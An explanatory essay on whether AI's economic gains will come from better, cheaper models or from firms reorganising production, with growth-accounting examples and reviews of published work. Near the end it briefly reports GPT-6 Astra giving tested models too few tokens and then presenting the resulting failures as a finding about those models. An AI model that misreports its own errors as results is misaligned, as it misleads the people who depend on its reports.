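# Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology: gains from better performance and gains from reorganising production

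## What a general-purpose technology is and the two kinds of gain

A general-purpose technology is one that many parts of the economy use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further innovation in the sectors that use it. The standard examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity and information technology all had big effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. Economists now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) is also a general-purpose technology and, if so, how soon output will rise. They often shorten the term to "GPT", which is also the name of a family of OpenAI's AI models, so using the full term avoids confusion.

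People who agree that AI is a general-purpose technology still disagree about where the gains will come from. Some expect most of the gains to come only after firms have reorganised production around AI, as factories did around the electric motor. Others expect them to come as AI itself gets better and cheaper, which is happening fast.

### Three properties

The usual definition comes from *General Purpose Technologies*, a working paper by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. They objected that growth theory treated technology as a black box. Growth models of the time could not distinguish the microprocessor from any other new gadget, while economic historians often singled out a few inventions that seemed to drive whole eras. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed three properties that set those inventions apart.

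The first is pervasiveness, meaning that a general-purpose technology performs a generic function that many products and processes need. The steam engine, and later the electric motor, provided continuous rotary motion, and electronics provides binary logic. Neither function's wide use was obvious in advance. People sewed, polished and cut by hand long before anyone thought of using a turning shaft for those jobs, and few would have described mixing fuel and air in a car engine as a computation.

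The second property is room for improvement. The technology performs its function better or at a lower price year after year. As it improves, costs fall for the sectors that already use it, and sectors that once found it too expensive begin to adopt it.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called the third property "innovational complementarities". When the core technology improves, research and development in the sectors that use it becomes more productive, and each good application in turn makes it more worthwhile to improve the core. This loop can speed up growth, but a chipmaker captures only part of what its customers gain from better chips, and a customer who invents a new use for chips receives nothing for enlarging the chipmaker's market. Each also has to guess what the other will invent next. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, if the two sides deal with each other only through ordinary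 market transactions, innovation on both sides comes "too little, too late". The theory therefore attributes the slow spread of these technologies partly to incentives.

The three properties together explain why economists expect such technologies to raise productivity growth for longer than others. An ordinary innovation raises productivity growth while firms are adopting it, but the effect fades once everyone has it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that continuing improvement in the core of a general-purpose technology creates new products and processes to adopt, so adoption starts again.

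The definition sets no threshold for how many sectors must use a technology or how fast it must improve. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) looked at a list that Richard Lipsey and two co-authors had drawn up using similar criteria. It ranged from the waterwheel and the railway to lasers, the internet and even the factory system. David and Wright worried that history might not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions, and suggested treating some entries as branches of more fundamental breakthroughs. People can therefore agree that AI is a general-purpose technology and still disagree about how large its effect will be and when it will come.

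### How economists measure the gain

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. One way to raise it is capital deepening, an increase in capital per hour worked. Capital here includes software and the results of research as well as machines and buildings. Total factor productivity is output relative to measured labour and capital combined, so its growth is the part of output growth that growth in those inputs does not explain.

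A simple identity ties the three together:

*growth in output per hour = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + growth in total factor productivity*

The reasoning goes back to the economist Robert Solow in the 1950s. Suppose that output *Y* depends on capital *K*, labour *L* and a level of technology *A*, in the form *Y = A × f(K, L)*. In competitive markets each input earns what it adds at the margin. If capital receives a share *s* of income, then 1% more capital raises output by *s*%, and 1% more labour raises it by (1 − *s*)%. Writing *g* for a growth rate:

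*g(Y) = g(A) + s × g(K) + (1 − s) × g(L)*

Subtracting *g(L)* from both sides gives the identity. *Productivity Measures*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook, lists the assumptions the derivation needs: competitive markets, constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output), and technical change that raises the yield of all inputs in the same proportion. Where a few firms have market power, or large firms produce more cheaply than small ones, the identity still holds, but part of measured total factor productivity is unrelated to technology.

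The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output per hour in American private business outside farming rose 2.2% in 2025. Capital per hour grew 2.3% and contributed 0.9 percentage points, which implies a capital share of roughly two-fifths. Total factor productivity contributed 0.8 points. Changes in the make-up of the workforce by age, education and sex, which the simple identity leaves out, contributed the remaining 0.4. (The parts miss the total by a tenth because of rounding.) A year earlier, output per hour had grown 3.0%, with 1.5 points from total factor productivity. Because this residual can nearly halve in a year, its value in any single year is a poor guide to the effect of one technology.

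Total factor productivity also combines several effects. The handbook lists technological change, economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources to better uses among them. Better technology may not appear there at all. When a firm buys more powerful machines, statisticians count much of the extra power as extra capital, so the benefit appears as capital deepening. When the same staff get more work done with the same measured capital, the benefit appears as total factor productivity, whether the cause was a free software upgrade or a better-arranged office. The identity sorts growth by whether measured inputs account for it, which is not what the dispute over AI is about.

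### Performance gains and reorganisation gains

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg pointed out that electric motors let factories spend less on energy and lay out the whole plant more efficiently. The energy saving was a performance gain, the extra output from a technology doing the same job better or more cheaply while the work around it stays the same. The new layout brought a reorganisation gain, the extra output from changing how work, plant, firms or products are arranged once a technology allows it.

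The difference between the two kinds of gain is easier to measure in a hypothetical example. Staff at an insurance office spend 10 hours on each claim, of which 3 go on drafting letters and reports and 7 on passing the file from desk to desk and checking one another's work.

Suppose the office buys an AI tool that makes drafting ten times faster and changes nothing else. Drafting now takes 0.3 hours and the hand-offs and checks still take 7, so a claim takes 7.3 hours instead of 10. Output per hour rises by 37%, since 10 divided by 7.3 is 1.37. Even instant drafting would raise it by only 43%, because the other 7 hours would remain.

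Now suppose instead that drafting stays at its old speed, but the software puts the whole file and all the policy rules in front of one clerk, who can carry a claim most of the way alone. That removes 4 hours of hand-offs. A claim takes 6 hours, and output per hour rises by 67%. (If the office could have dropped those hand-offs without any software, the gain is real but the technology deserves no credit for it.)

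With both changes, a claim takes 3.3 hours and output per hour is about 3.03 times what it was. Multiplying the two separate gains, 1.37 and 1.67, gives only 2.28, because the hours saved add up (2.7 plus 4) while output per hour depends on the hours that are left. Cutting one hour raises output per hour by 11% for a 10-hour claim and by 30% for a 4.3-hour claim. The same drafting tool therefore raises output per hour by more in the reorganised office, where drafting is 50% of the work, than in the old one, where it was 30%.

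This makes it awkward to say how much of the improvement came from each change. In 100 hours the old office settled 10 claims and the new one settles 30.3, a gain of 20.3. The credit depends on which change comes first in the count:

| Counted first | Claims per 100 hours | Credit to faster drafting | Credit to fewer hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster drafting | 10 → 13.7 → 30.3 | 3.7 (18%) | 16.6 (82%) |
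| Fewer hand-offs | 10 → 16.7 → 30.3 | 13.6 (67%) | 6.7 (33%) |

Both rows are correct. A manager who wanted a single figure could average them, which gives drafting 43% of the gain, or count hours saved, which gives it 40% in either order, but these are conventions for dividing a gain that the two changes produced jointly. The losses from removing each change can't serve as shares either, because they add up to more than the whole gain. The office would settle 13.6 fewer claims without the fast drafting and 16.6 fewer without the reorganisation, a total of 30.2, which is about one and a half times the gain.

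The same difficulty arises in the history of technology. Accounts of steam or electricity usually start with the machine and then turn to the reorganisation. Counting the gains in that order attributes all of the joint part to reorganisation. The statement that most of the gain came from reorganising may then be arithmetically true but still lead readers to conclude, wrongly, that the machine mattered little.

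One kind of gain can also lead to the other. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that must all be completed. AI can do several consecutive steps, with a person checking only the last result. In the paper's example, a data scientist has to find data, analyse it and draft a report. Checking the report takes the same effort whether AI wrote only the report or did the analysis as well, but the longer run is more likely to contain a failure. As AI becomes more reliable, longer runs become worthwhile and the checks in between disappear. In the claims office, a tool whose drafts no longer needed a second reader would reduce the 7 hours as well as the 3. By the definitions above, removing that check is a reorganisation gain because the work around the tool has changed, but better performance made the change worthwhile.

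Demirer and colleagues also distinguish the short run, in which a firm decides where to use AI within fixed jobs, from the long run, in which it can redesign the jobs. They expect larger effects in the long run. Better AI lowers costs smoothly under any fixed arrangement of jobs, but at certain levels of AI quality a different arrangement becomes cheapest and the firm's use of AI changes abruptly. A modest improvement in AI can therefore have a very small or very large effect, depending on how close the firm is to one of those levels.

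### What each reading predicts

The two views are sometimes called "structural transformation" and "performance scaling". Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, uses these phrases to argue that most accounts of AI dwell too much on performance. The first phrase can confuse readers because it has a different meaning elsewhere in economics. *Growth and Structural Transformation* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2013) explains that it refers to the movement of activity between agriculture, manufacturing and services. In the debate over AI it means reorganised production, which doesn't require such movement. When the claims office reorganises, its clerks all stay in the insurance business. "Reorganisation reading" and "performance reading" are plainer names for the two views.

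On the reorganisation reading, most of AI's economic effect will come only after firms reorganise production, which could take decades. Firms have to work out how to reorganise, retrain people, and give up equipment and routines that still work. David and Wright attributed much of the delay in electrifying American factories to this last obstacle, because replacing a plant that still worked was not profitable. New firms should gain first because they have little to dismantle, along with established firms that have the skill and private knowledge to adapt a general tool to their own work. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, follows earlier economists in calling such adaptation "co-invention" and gives the example of the consultancy KPMG. KPMG bought an AI assistant that the software company SAP also sells to its competitors, and connected it to 200,000 pages of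 its own records of past software migrations, which competitors cannot buy. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. One company's account proves little about firms in general. Castellacci's review of the wider research finds that AI adoption is concentrated in large, young and already digitalised firms, which fits the reading, but adoption does not show which firms profit from AI.

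On the performance reading, rising capability and falling cost can produce most of the effect without a long wait for reorganisation. In the claims office, the drafting tool was limited because it affected only 3 of the 10 hours spent on a claim. A system that did all the work ten times faster, including hand-offs and checks, would cut the total to 1 hour without any reorganisation, which is faster than the reorganised office. Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence), makes a forceful case of this kind about timing. Aschenbrenner argued that AI systems of middling ability take a great deal of tedious work to fit into a business. A "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that joins a company, reads its documents and messages colleagues like a new employee, takes far less. Such agents might arrive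 before firms had finished adapting to the weaker systems, and the economic value of AI would then jump. If that is right, output should follow capability and price, perhaps abruptly, and old-fashioned firms should gain along with modern ones because the agents fit into existing jobs. Any one firm would also struggle to stay ahead for long with a tool that its rivals could quickly buy.

Aschenbrenner agrees with the other side that firms must change their workflows before weaker AI systems produce gains, so much of the disagreement is about how capable AI has to become before a firm can benefit without reorganising, and how soon it will get there.

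The long lags between past technologies and higher productivity don't establish whether the gains came from better performance or from reorganising production. According to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, a summary of Crafts's research, a lag can occur because the technology improves only gradually, because the quality-adjusted price of the equipment falls only gradually, or because investment in reorganisation takes time. Only the third cause involves reorganisation. If a technology stayed poor and expensive for fifty years, productivity gains would be delayed by fifty years even if they came entirely from better performance. Better evidence is whether output per hour rose in places where the technology was already good and cheap but nobody had yet reorganised the work.

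## The case that gains depend on reorganising production

To make the most of an electric motor or an AI model, somebody has to invent a suitable factory layout, product or job description, pay for it and find out whether it works. Those who expect a long wait for the gains argue that this process is slow, and that better technology does not remove the reasons it is slow.

### Makers and users wait for each other

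A made-up example shows how Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's loop between better chips and new uses for them can fail to start.

In a simple example, a chipmaker and a toolmaker are each considering a research project that costs $5 million. One project alone creates $6 million of value, but the two together create $18 million, because a better tool makes fuller use of a better chip. The prices the two firms charge split the value equally between them, whoever pays for the research. Each cell of the table gives the chipmaker's profit first and the toolmaker's second, in millions of dollars.

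| | Toolmaker invests | Toolmaker waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Chipmaker invests** | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| **Chipmaker waits** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

A firm that invests alone pays 5 and receives 3, so it loses money on a project that creates more value than it costs. Both firms invest and earn 4 if each expects the other to invest, but if each expects the other to wait, both wait, and neither can do better by investing alone. The same technology at the same cost can therefore lead to rapid progress or to none, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

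Higher costs make this worse. At a cost of 8, each firm would still make a profit of 1 if both invested, but a firm that waited while the other invested would make 3, so neither invests, whatever it expects the other to do. Suppose the cost starts at 8 and falls a little each year. The two projects together are worthwhile from the start, but the firms won't both invest until the cost drops below 6, and they may keep waiting for each other until it drops below 3, when investing alone becomes profitable.

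A contract to share the costs would solve the problem in the example. In practice the chipmaker would need such contracts with hundreds of industries, covering inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

People who expect a long wait rely on the theory because the users' side of the loop includes the new layouts and products that bring reorganisation gains. But the loop also needs the makers' side, which consists of better performance. The theory explains why gains are delayed, but it doesn't show that reorganisation contributes the larger part of them.

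### Output can fall before it rises

*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1994) builds a similar delay into a model of the whole economy. In the model, a new general-purpose technology is useless until other firms have developed enough complementary inputs for it, such as components, and those developed for the previous technology do not fit. *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth* (Petsas, 2003) describes the cycle that follows. At first, firms keep producing with the old technology while some workers develop components for the new one, and output declines. Later, producers switch to the new technology while component development continues.

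In an invented example of such a dip, an economy of 100 workers makes 100 units a year. When a new technology appears, 10 workers leave production to develop components for it, and output falls to 90. The other 90 keep using the old technology because the new one is still worse with so few components. After five years there are enough components for them to switch, and each makes 1.3 units a year instead of 1, which raises output to 117. By then the economy has lost 50 units, and it needs about three more years to make them up.

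Output per worker fell by a tenth during the wait, although nobody had become worse at their job. The ten developers' hours counted as labour, but their half-finished components did not count as output. (The "productivity J-curve", a dip and later rise in measured productivity, rests on similar reasoning.)

In Helpman and Trajtenberg's sequel, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, sectors adopt the technology one after another. Each adoption sets off its own two-phase cycle, and sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence. An observer partway through the sequence could easily conclude that the technology was a disappointment.

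These results are theoretical. Helpman and Trajtenberg simulated their first model over a wide range of parameters and suggested only that electrification, and perhaps computing, might fit the pattern. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that old complements are useless. AI runs on computers, networks and databases that many firms already own, so their costly first phase could be much shorter than the model implies.

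### Better predictions can disrupt the rest of a firm

Owning the right equipment may not be enough, because decisions inside a firm depend on one another. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, model a firm in which one unit starts to follow an AI system's predictions and another unit has to coordinate with the first. Their running example is a retailer that decides what to recommend to each customer and what to keep in stock.

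Without AI, the recommending unit doesn't know what a particular customer wants, so it recommends the bestseller to everyone. The stockroom staff know this and always have the bestseller ready. The Book of the Month Club, which started in 1926, similarly sent the same book to every subscriber. When AI reveals what each customer wants, the recommendations vary. The stockroom staff can't see them, so they keep preparing the bestseller and now often have the wrong book ready.

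How much this harms a firm depends on how modular the firm is, meaning how far one decision can earn money even when the other goes wrong. Agrawal and colleagues, drawing on Bresnahan, argue that Amazon is fairly modular. A shopper there may buy a second-best item because it is in stock and convenient. Stitch Fix, which chooses clothes and posts them to its customers, is not modular. Customers return what they dislike, so having a shirt in stock doesn't help if the customer doesn't want it.

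Agrawal and colleagues write the firm's return as

*R = m(αF + γS) + (1 − m)βFS*

The variable *F* is 1 if the recommendation suits the customer, and *S* is 1 if the stock matches the recommendation. Each is otherwise 0. The degree of modularity, *m*, runs from 0 to 1. A good recommendation is worth *α* by itself and matching stock is worth *γ*. Getting both right in a tightly integrated firm is worth *β*, which by assumption is more than *α* + *γ*.

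The bestseller is the right recommendation with probability *ρ*. The recommending unit can also pay *c* per message to tell the stockroom whenever it recommends something other than the bestseller. The table gives the expected return in each case, both as a formula and for *α* = 40, *γ* = 20, *β* = 100, *ρ* = 0.4 and *c* = 10, numbers chosen here for illustration.

| | Expected return | Modular firm (*m* = 1) | Integrated firm (*m* = 0) |
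|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | *m(ρα + γ) + (1 − m)ρβ* | 36 | 40 |
| AI, no messages | *m(α + ργ) + (1 − m)ρβ* | 48 | 40 |
| AI and messages | *m(α + γ) + (1 − m)β − (1 − ρ)c* | 54 | 94 |

In this model, AI by itself adds nothing to the integrated firm. It raises the share of recommendations that are correct from 40% to 100%, but the share that match the firm's stock falls from 100% to 40%. With or without AI, the recommended item is both correct and in stock 40% of the time. Because the AI already predicts perfectly, improving its predictions could not help.

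The modular firm does gain from AI alone, because better recommendations are worth more than the stock mismatches cost. If *γ* were larger than *α*, it too would do better to ignore the AI.

AI also changes which kind of firm earns the most. Without AI, the integrated firm earns slightly more than the modular one. With AI but no communication between the firm's two units, the modular firm earns more. Once the units can communicate, the integrated firm earns by far the most. In the published version, *Artificial intelligence adoption and system‐wide change*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) also conclude that AI needs either looser ties between decisions or better coordination of them.

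The 94 in the last row depends on a large *β* and on messages being easy to send, and we cannot use the model to estimate how many firms resemble Stitch Fix. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a prediction made by software is easier to pass on than one made by a person. If AI makes coordination easy as well as necessary, the reorganisation may sometimes involve little more than connecting two databases.

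*To understand AI adoption focus on the interdependencies*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes how slowly the telephone company AT&T replaced its manual switchboards. It draws on research by Feigenbaum and Gross, who found that the company could not simply swap operators for machines because call switching was tied to nearly every other activity in the business.

### Uses that nobody has invented yet

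In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, Bresnahan (2024) argues that early commercial uses of AI were extremely profitable but narrow. They succeeded where firms did not first need a "digital transformation", the rebuilding of a business around data and software. Similar uses throughout the economy would bring a growth boom, but they require further invention, and every path Bresnahan examines includes digital transformation as a key step.

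In an earlier chapter, *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021), Bresnahan identified two kinds of large-scale AI use: engines that match consumers with products, and user interfaces. These uses brought in hundreds of billions of dollars without replacing human work task by task. For example, software now rearranges the whole shop for each visitor, which no clerk did before. Bresnahan therefore looks for AI's effect in the redesign of whole systems and doubts that it can be predicted from a list of tasks a machine could take over.

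In the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a transcript of an August 2024 panel, Bresnahan explains why those uses came first. Modern AI is statistical, so it makes some mistakes. When Amazon shows a shopper four products, a bad suggestion does almost no harm, because the shopper ignores it. In most other work a mistake does serious harm, and someone has to invent a way of organising the work that keeps the harm small.

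Carol Corrado, an economist who studies productivity, gave the panel two examples of such arrangements. Some firms load their product manuals into a language model that answers customers' questions, and train it to hand over to a human expert when it finds no answer. At Siemens, software that monitored factory machines at first only advised a worker to adjust a dial. The company compared the advice with what workers did, and let the software turn the dial itself once its advice had been right 99.9% of the time. Corrado said this took years for one dial, and Bresnahan said it would take decades for the economy as a whole.

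Corrado also explained why one firm's success may not spread quickly to its competitors. They can copy the technology almost for free, but applying it usefully often depends on data that each firm has to collect for itself. Pooling data can help. For example, lenders share the records behind credit scores, and the company Carfax improved information in the used-car market by attaching accident histories to individual cars.

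Bresnahan estimated that, at the time of the panel, about 6% of American companies had an AI application that their management had heard of. Many more use AI now. The systems also make fewer mistakes, which weakens this part of the argument because firms need less protection against errors. But a firm still has to find out how reliable a system is in its own work, as Siemens did, and that can take longer than installing it.

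Bresnahan also described how the wait could be shortened. Personal computers became far more valuable in the 1990s, when graphical interfaces let anyone use them to reach a company's systems. Building AI into ordinary business software might similarly make it more valuable to companies with few technical staff.

### From a capability to an economic effect

In a widely read 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned this kind of argument into a general view of AI as a "normal" technology, meaning that it should be treated like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan separates four stages between a discovery and its effect on the economy.

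| Stage | Example | Evidence of progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Making a capability reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

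Evidence of progress at one stage does not prove progress at another, though people often treat it as if it did. An AI system that passes the bar exam has shown a capability, but, as Narayanan remarks, lawyers' daily work is not answering exam questions.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) do not expect AI research to stall, but they expect slow economic effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, because better models do not remove the obstacles to adaptation. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. They also say that AI tends to speed up parts of a workflow that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or other outside constraints hold up the rest. In legal services, competition is so strong that the extra output can feed an arms race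 instead of benefiting society.

Their guide mentions one partial remedy for the standoff between makers and users. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them fit AI to their work. This is like the chipmaker in the earlier example paying part of the toolmaker's costs.

Narayanan adds that slow adoption can hold back invention, because AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn from use, as self-driving cars did over decades. Slow adoption is less of a limit where a system can get feedback without customers. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

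The critical essay accepts more of the argument about timing than its title suggests. It judges Narayanan and Kapoor "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It mainly objects to the comparison with electricity, because earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI can do some of the thinking itself. Past lags may therefore be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

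The critical essay also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that general-purpose models do not spare companies the work of writing the rest of an application by hand. It replies that, a year later, some companies write very little code by hand, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90% of its own code. This reply is convincing for product development but applies less to adaptation, where the obstacles are habits, rules and other organisations.

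Scott Alexander, a writer and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, raised the different objection that AI may soon improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system, though they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself.

Their forecast doesn't depend on slow invention, so neither a disappointing new model nor a brilliant one counts against it. A rapid rise in output after a jump in AI capability would count against it if the firms involved had changed little else.

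### Does AI spread faster because people already own the devices?

People can use a chatbot without having to wire a factory or buy a first computer. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used AI tools by late 2024, a faster early uptake than that of personal computers or the internet. If AI skips the slowest part of earlier technological revolutions, it may not follow their timetables.

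Narayanan and Kapoor reply by distinguishing access to AI from use of it. By Narayanan's figures, the 40% of adults who were using generative AI used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that AI raises output by a quarter while people are using it. More use would increase the overall gain, and so would better AI. At the current rate, raising output per hour by 10% would require people to use AI for 40% of their working time, but if AI doubled output while in use, 10% would be enough.

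The guide gives other examples of shallow use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

"Thinking" models reason at length before they answer. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide reports that almost a year after these models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. It also reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A change to the product was enough to increase use, without people needing years to change their habits. This suggests that some of what looks like slow adoption is poor design, which companies can fix quickly.

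*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that surveys of individuals leave out companies that connect AI directly to their own software, and probably miss the heaviest users. This criticism is especially fair for the working-hours figure, because an AI system running in the background takes up nobody's working hours. The essay also argues that search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades, are better comparisons than the personal computer.

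Narayanan and Kapoor grant that instant availability has probably made AI spread slightly faster. The effect may be larger than that, given what happened with the thinking models. But hospitals still have to redesign their procedures, and lawmakers still have to change the law on who is liable for a wrong diagnosis, even when everyone has a chatbot on their phone. We therefore can't infer much from fast access about how long those changes will take.

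### What the extra output is for

The economist Diane Coyle (2026) argues in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* that growth comes from meeting human needs and wants, so it depends on finding unsolved problems whose solutions people value. She complains that nearly all economic studies of AI are about how far it could raise productivity, and few are about what the higher productivity would be for. Anthropic's recent scenarios, for example, derive growth rates of 2.4% to 15.4% a year from AI's effects on jobs.

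Printing is one of Coyle's examples. A fifteenth-century scribe took about two years to finish an illuminated manuscript, and Europe produced perhaps 50,000 a year. On those figures, copying occupied about 100,000 people. If Europeans had wanted no more than those 50,000 books a year, the press could only have saved that labour. Within 50 years printers were producing millions of books a year, few of which anyone would have copied by hand.

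A technology that makes something cheap also tends to shrink as a share of the economy. Electricity generation is now about 2% of British GDP and printing 0.5%. Coyle expects the same to happen to AI. As machines make many kinds of thinking cheap and abundant, activities that stay scarce will become relatively more valuable, and Coyle guesses that these will be the ones that rely on trust and human relationships.

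Something that makes up a small share of GDP can still bring large benefits, and Coyle calls electricity fundamental to the economy even though it no longer drives growth. Coyle also gives an example of how much people can gain from a lower price alone. In the middle of the nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light, but by the late twentieth century less than half a second's work was enough. Someone who read no more than before therefore saved almost three hours' work for each hour of reading.

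That gain can't be repeated, because even free light would now save the reader less than half a second. Coyle's argument is therefore strongest for services that are already cheap, where further growth has to come from other things people want. Legal advice, medical care and custom software are still expensive, and AI that made them much cheaper could bring large gains before new products were needed.

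## The case that better AI performance can deliver the gains

Those who expect most of AI's economic effect to come from better and cheaper AI make four claims. The first is that AI grows more capable every year while its cost falls. The second is that once an AI system can do a whole remote job, a firm can put it in an existing role without redesigning anything. The third is that where firms have to change, AI can plan and carry out the change, or new firms built around AI can take their customers. The fourth is that AI that does AI research will produce better AI sooner. The claim about capability has the strongest evidence, and people can accept it while doubting the others.

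### Capability and cost

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner traced AI's progress to more computing power, better algorithms and "unhobbling", or removing limits that stop a model from using its abilities, for example by giving a chatbot tools. Each year, developers were training their leading models with about three times as much computing power, and better algorithms helped about as much as another threefold increase. Multiplied together, these gains made "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it, grow roughly tenfold a year. Aschenbrenner expected capability to keep rising with effective compute, as it had from one GPT model to the next.

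Capability is harder to measure than computing power. Models tend to reach the top of any one benchmark, or standard test, within one to three years, according to *Interpreting ECI* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 161, according to the news site ProPakistani. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later took the lead with 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

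That is a rise of 13 points in five months, when the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Part of the increase may come from changes in the measurement, because Epoch AI's November figure for GPT-6 Astra was 169 instead of 166. A single score also doesn't show differences between skills. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A point on the index has no fixed value in dollars or hours, so we can't infer from a record score how much more an economy could produce.

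Computing has also become cheaper. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say computing power has historically grown by 20–30% a year under Moore's law. If a dollar buys that much more computing each year, the price of a given calculation falls by 17–23% a year.

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. A million tokens is more text than *War and Peace*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 is priced at $40 per million output tokens, and calls it considerably cheaper than the slower, less capable Fable 5.1. But models that reason at length use many tokens before they answer, so the price of a finished task is more informative than the price per token.

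In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared the cost of having AI models and human experts plan experiments for the same research tasks. An attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an attempt by a human expert cost $9,123, with computing included in both figures. They also made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, which made its results statistically indistinguishable from those of Opus 5.5, but it cost 42% more.

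The best models are still too expensive for much of the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, point out that Fable 5.2 already costs too much to use for many tasks. For those tasks, the gains depend on how soon a cheap model becomes good enough.

### AI workers in existing jobs

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a system much like Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker". It would work on its own on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed, as a capable employee would. Firms already have job descriptions, managers and training documents for employees. If these work for AI too, a firm can benefit without reorganising its work.

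AI that can do people's jobs could also let an economy grow faster. Suppose a bakery has ten bakers and ten ovens. Ten more ovens would add little bread, because nobody would be free to use them. But if the owner could buy machines to do the bakers' work, doubling the machines and the ovens would double the output, and the owner could do it again the next year. An economy can build machines much faster than it can raise and educate people. Growiec and Prettner conclude that, once machines can do all essential work, output growth could approach the 20–30% a year at which computing power has grown. They assume that energy and other equipment will not limit this growth.

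Trammell and Korinek's (2023) literature review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, also found that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. RAND, an American research organisation, simulated an economy in which AI only assists people and one in which it can replace whole workers. Annual GDP growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher in the second. RAND presents this as an upper bound because the simulation assumes that developers make advanced AI safe and that firms deploy it successfully. All these results concern AI that can replace workers completely, and growth could be far lower if a few essential tasks, or "weak links", still needed people.

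AI systems can't yet work to the standard expected of employees, at least in the jobs that Epoch AI knows best. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they use for employees. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back all of these two models' work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models.

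An AI system that scores 65% doesn't necessarily save 65% of the labour, because people may still have to check and repair its work. Suppose an employee takes 10 hours to write a report. If the employee instead spends 3 hours checking an AI draft and 4 hours repairing it, the firm saves 3 hours. If a better draft takes just as long to check but only 1 hour to repair, the firm saves 6 hours. If drafts become so reliable that nobody needs to check them, the firm saves all 10. That last improvement in quality may be small, but it saves another 4 hours, more than the 3 hours saved by the previous improvement.

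This pattern supports the view that better performance can deliver the gains in one respect, because it explains how benchmark scores can rise for years with little economic effect and why the effect could then come quickly. Epoch has seen a small example in its own work. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

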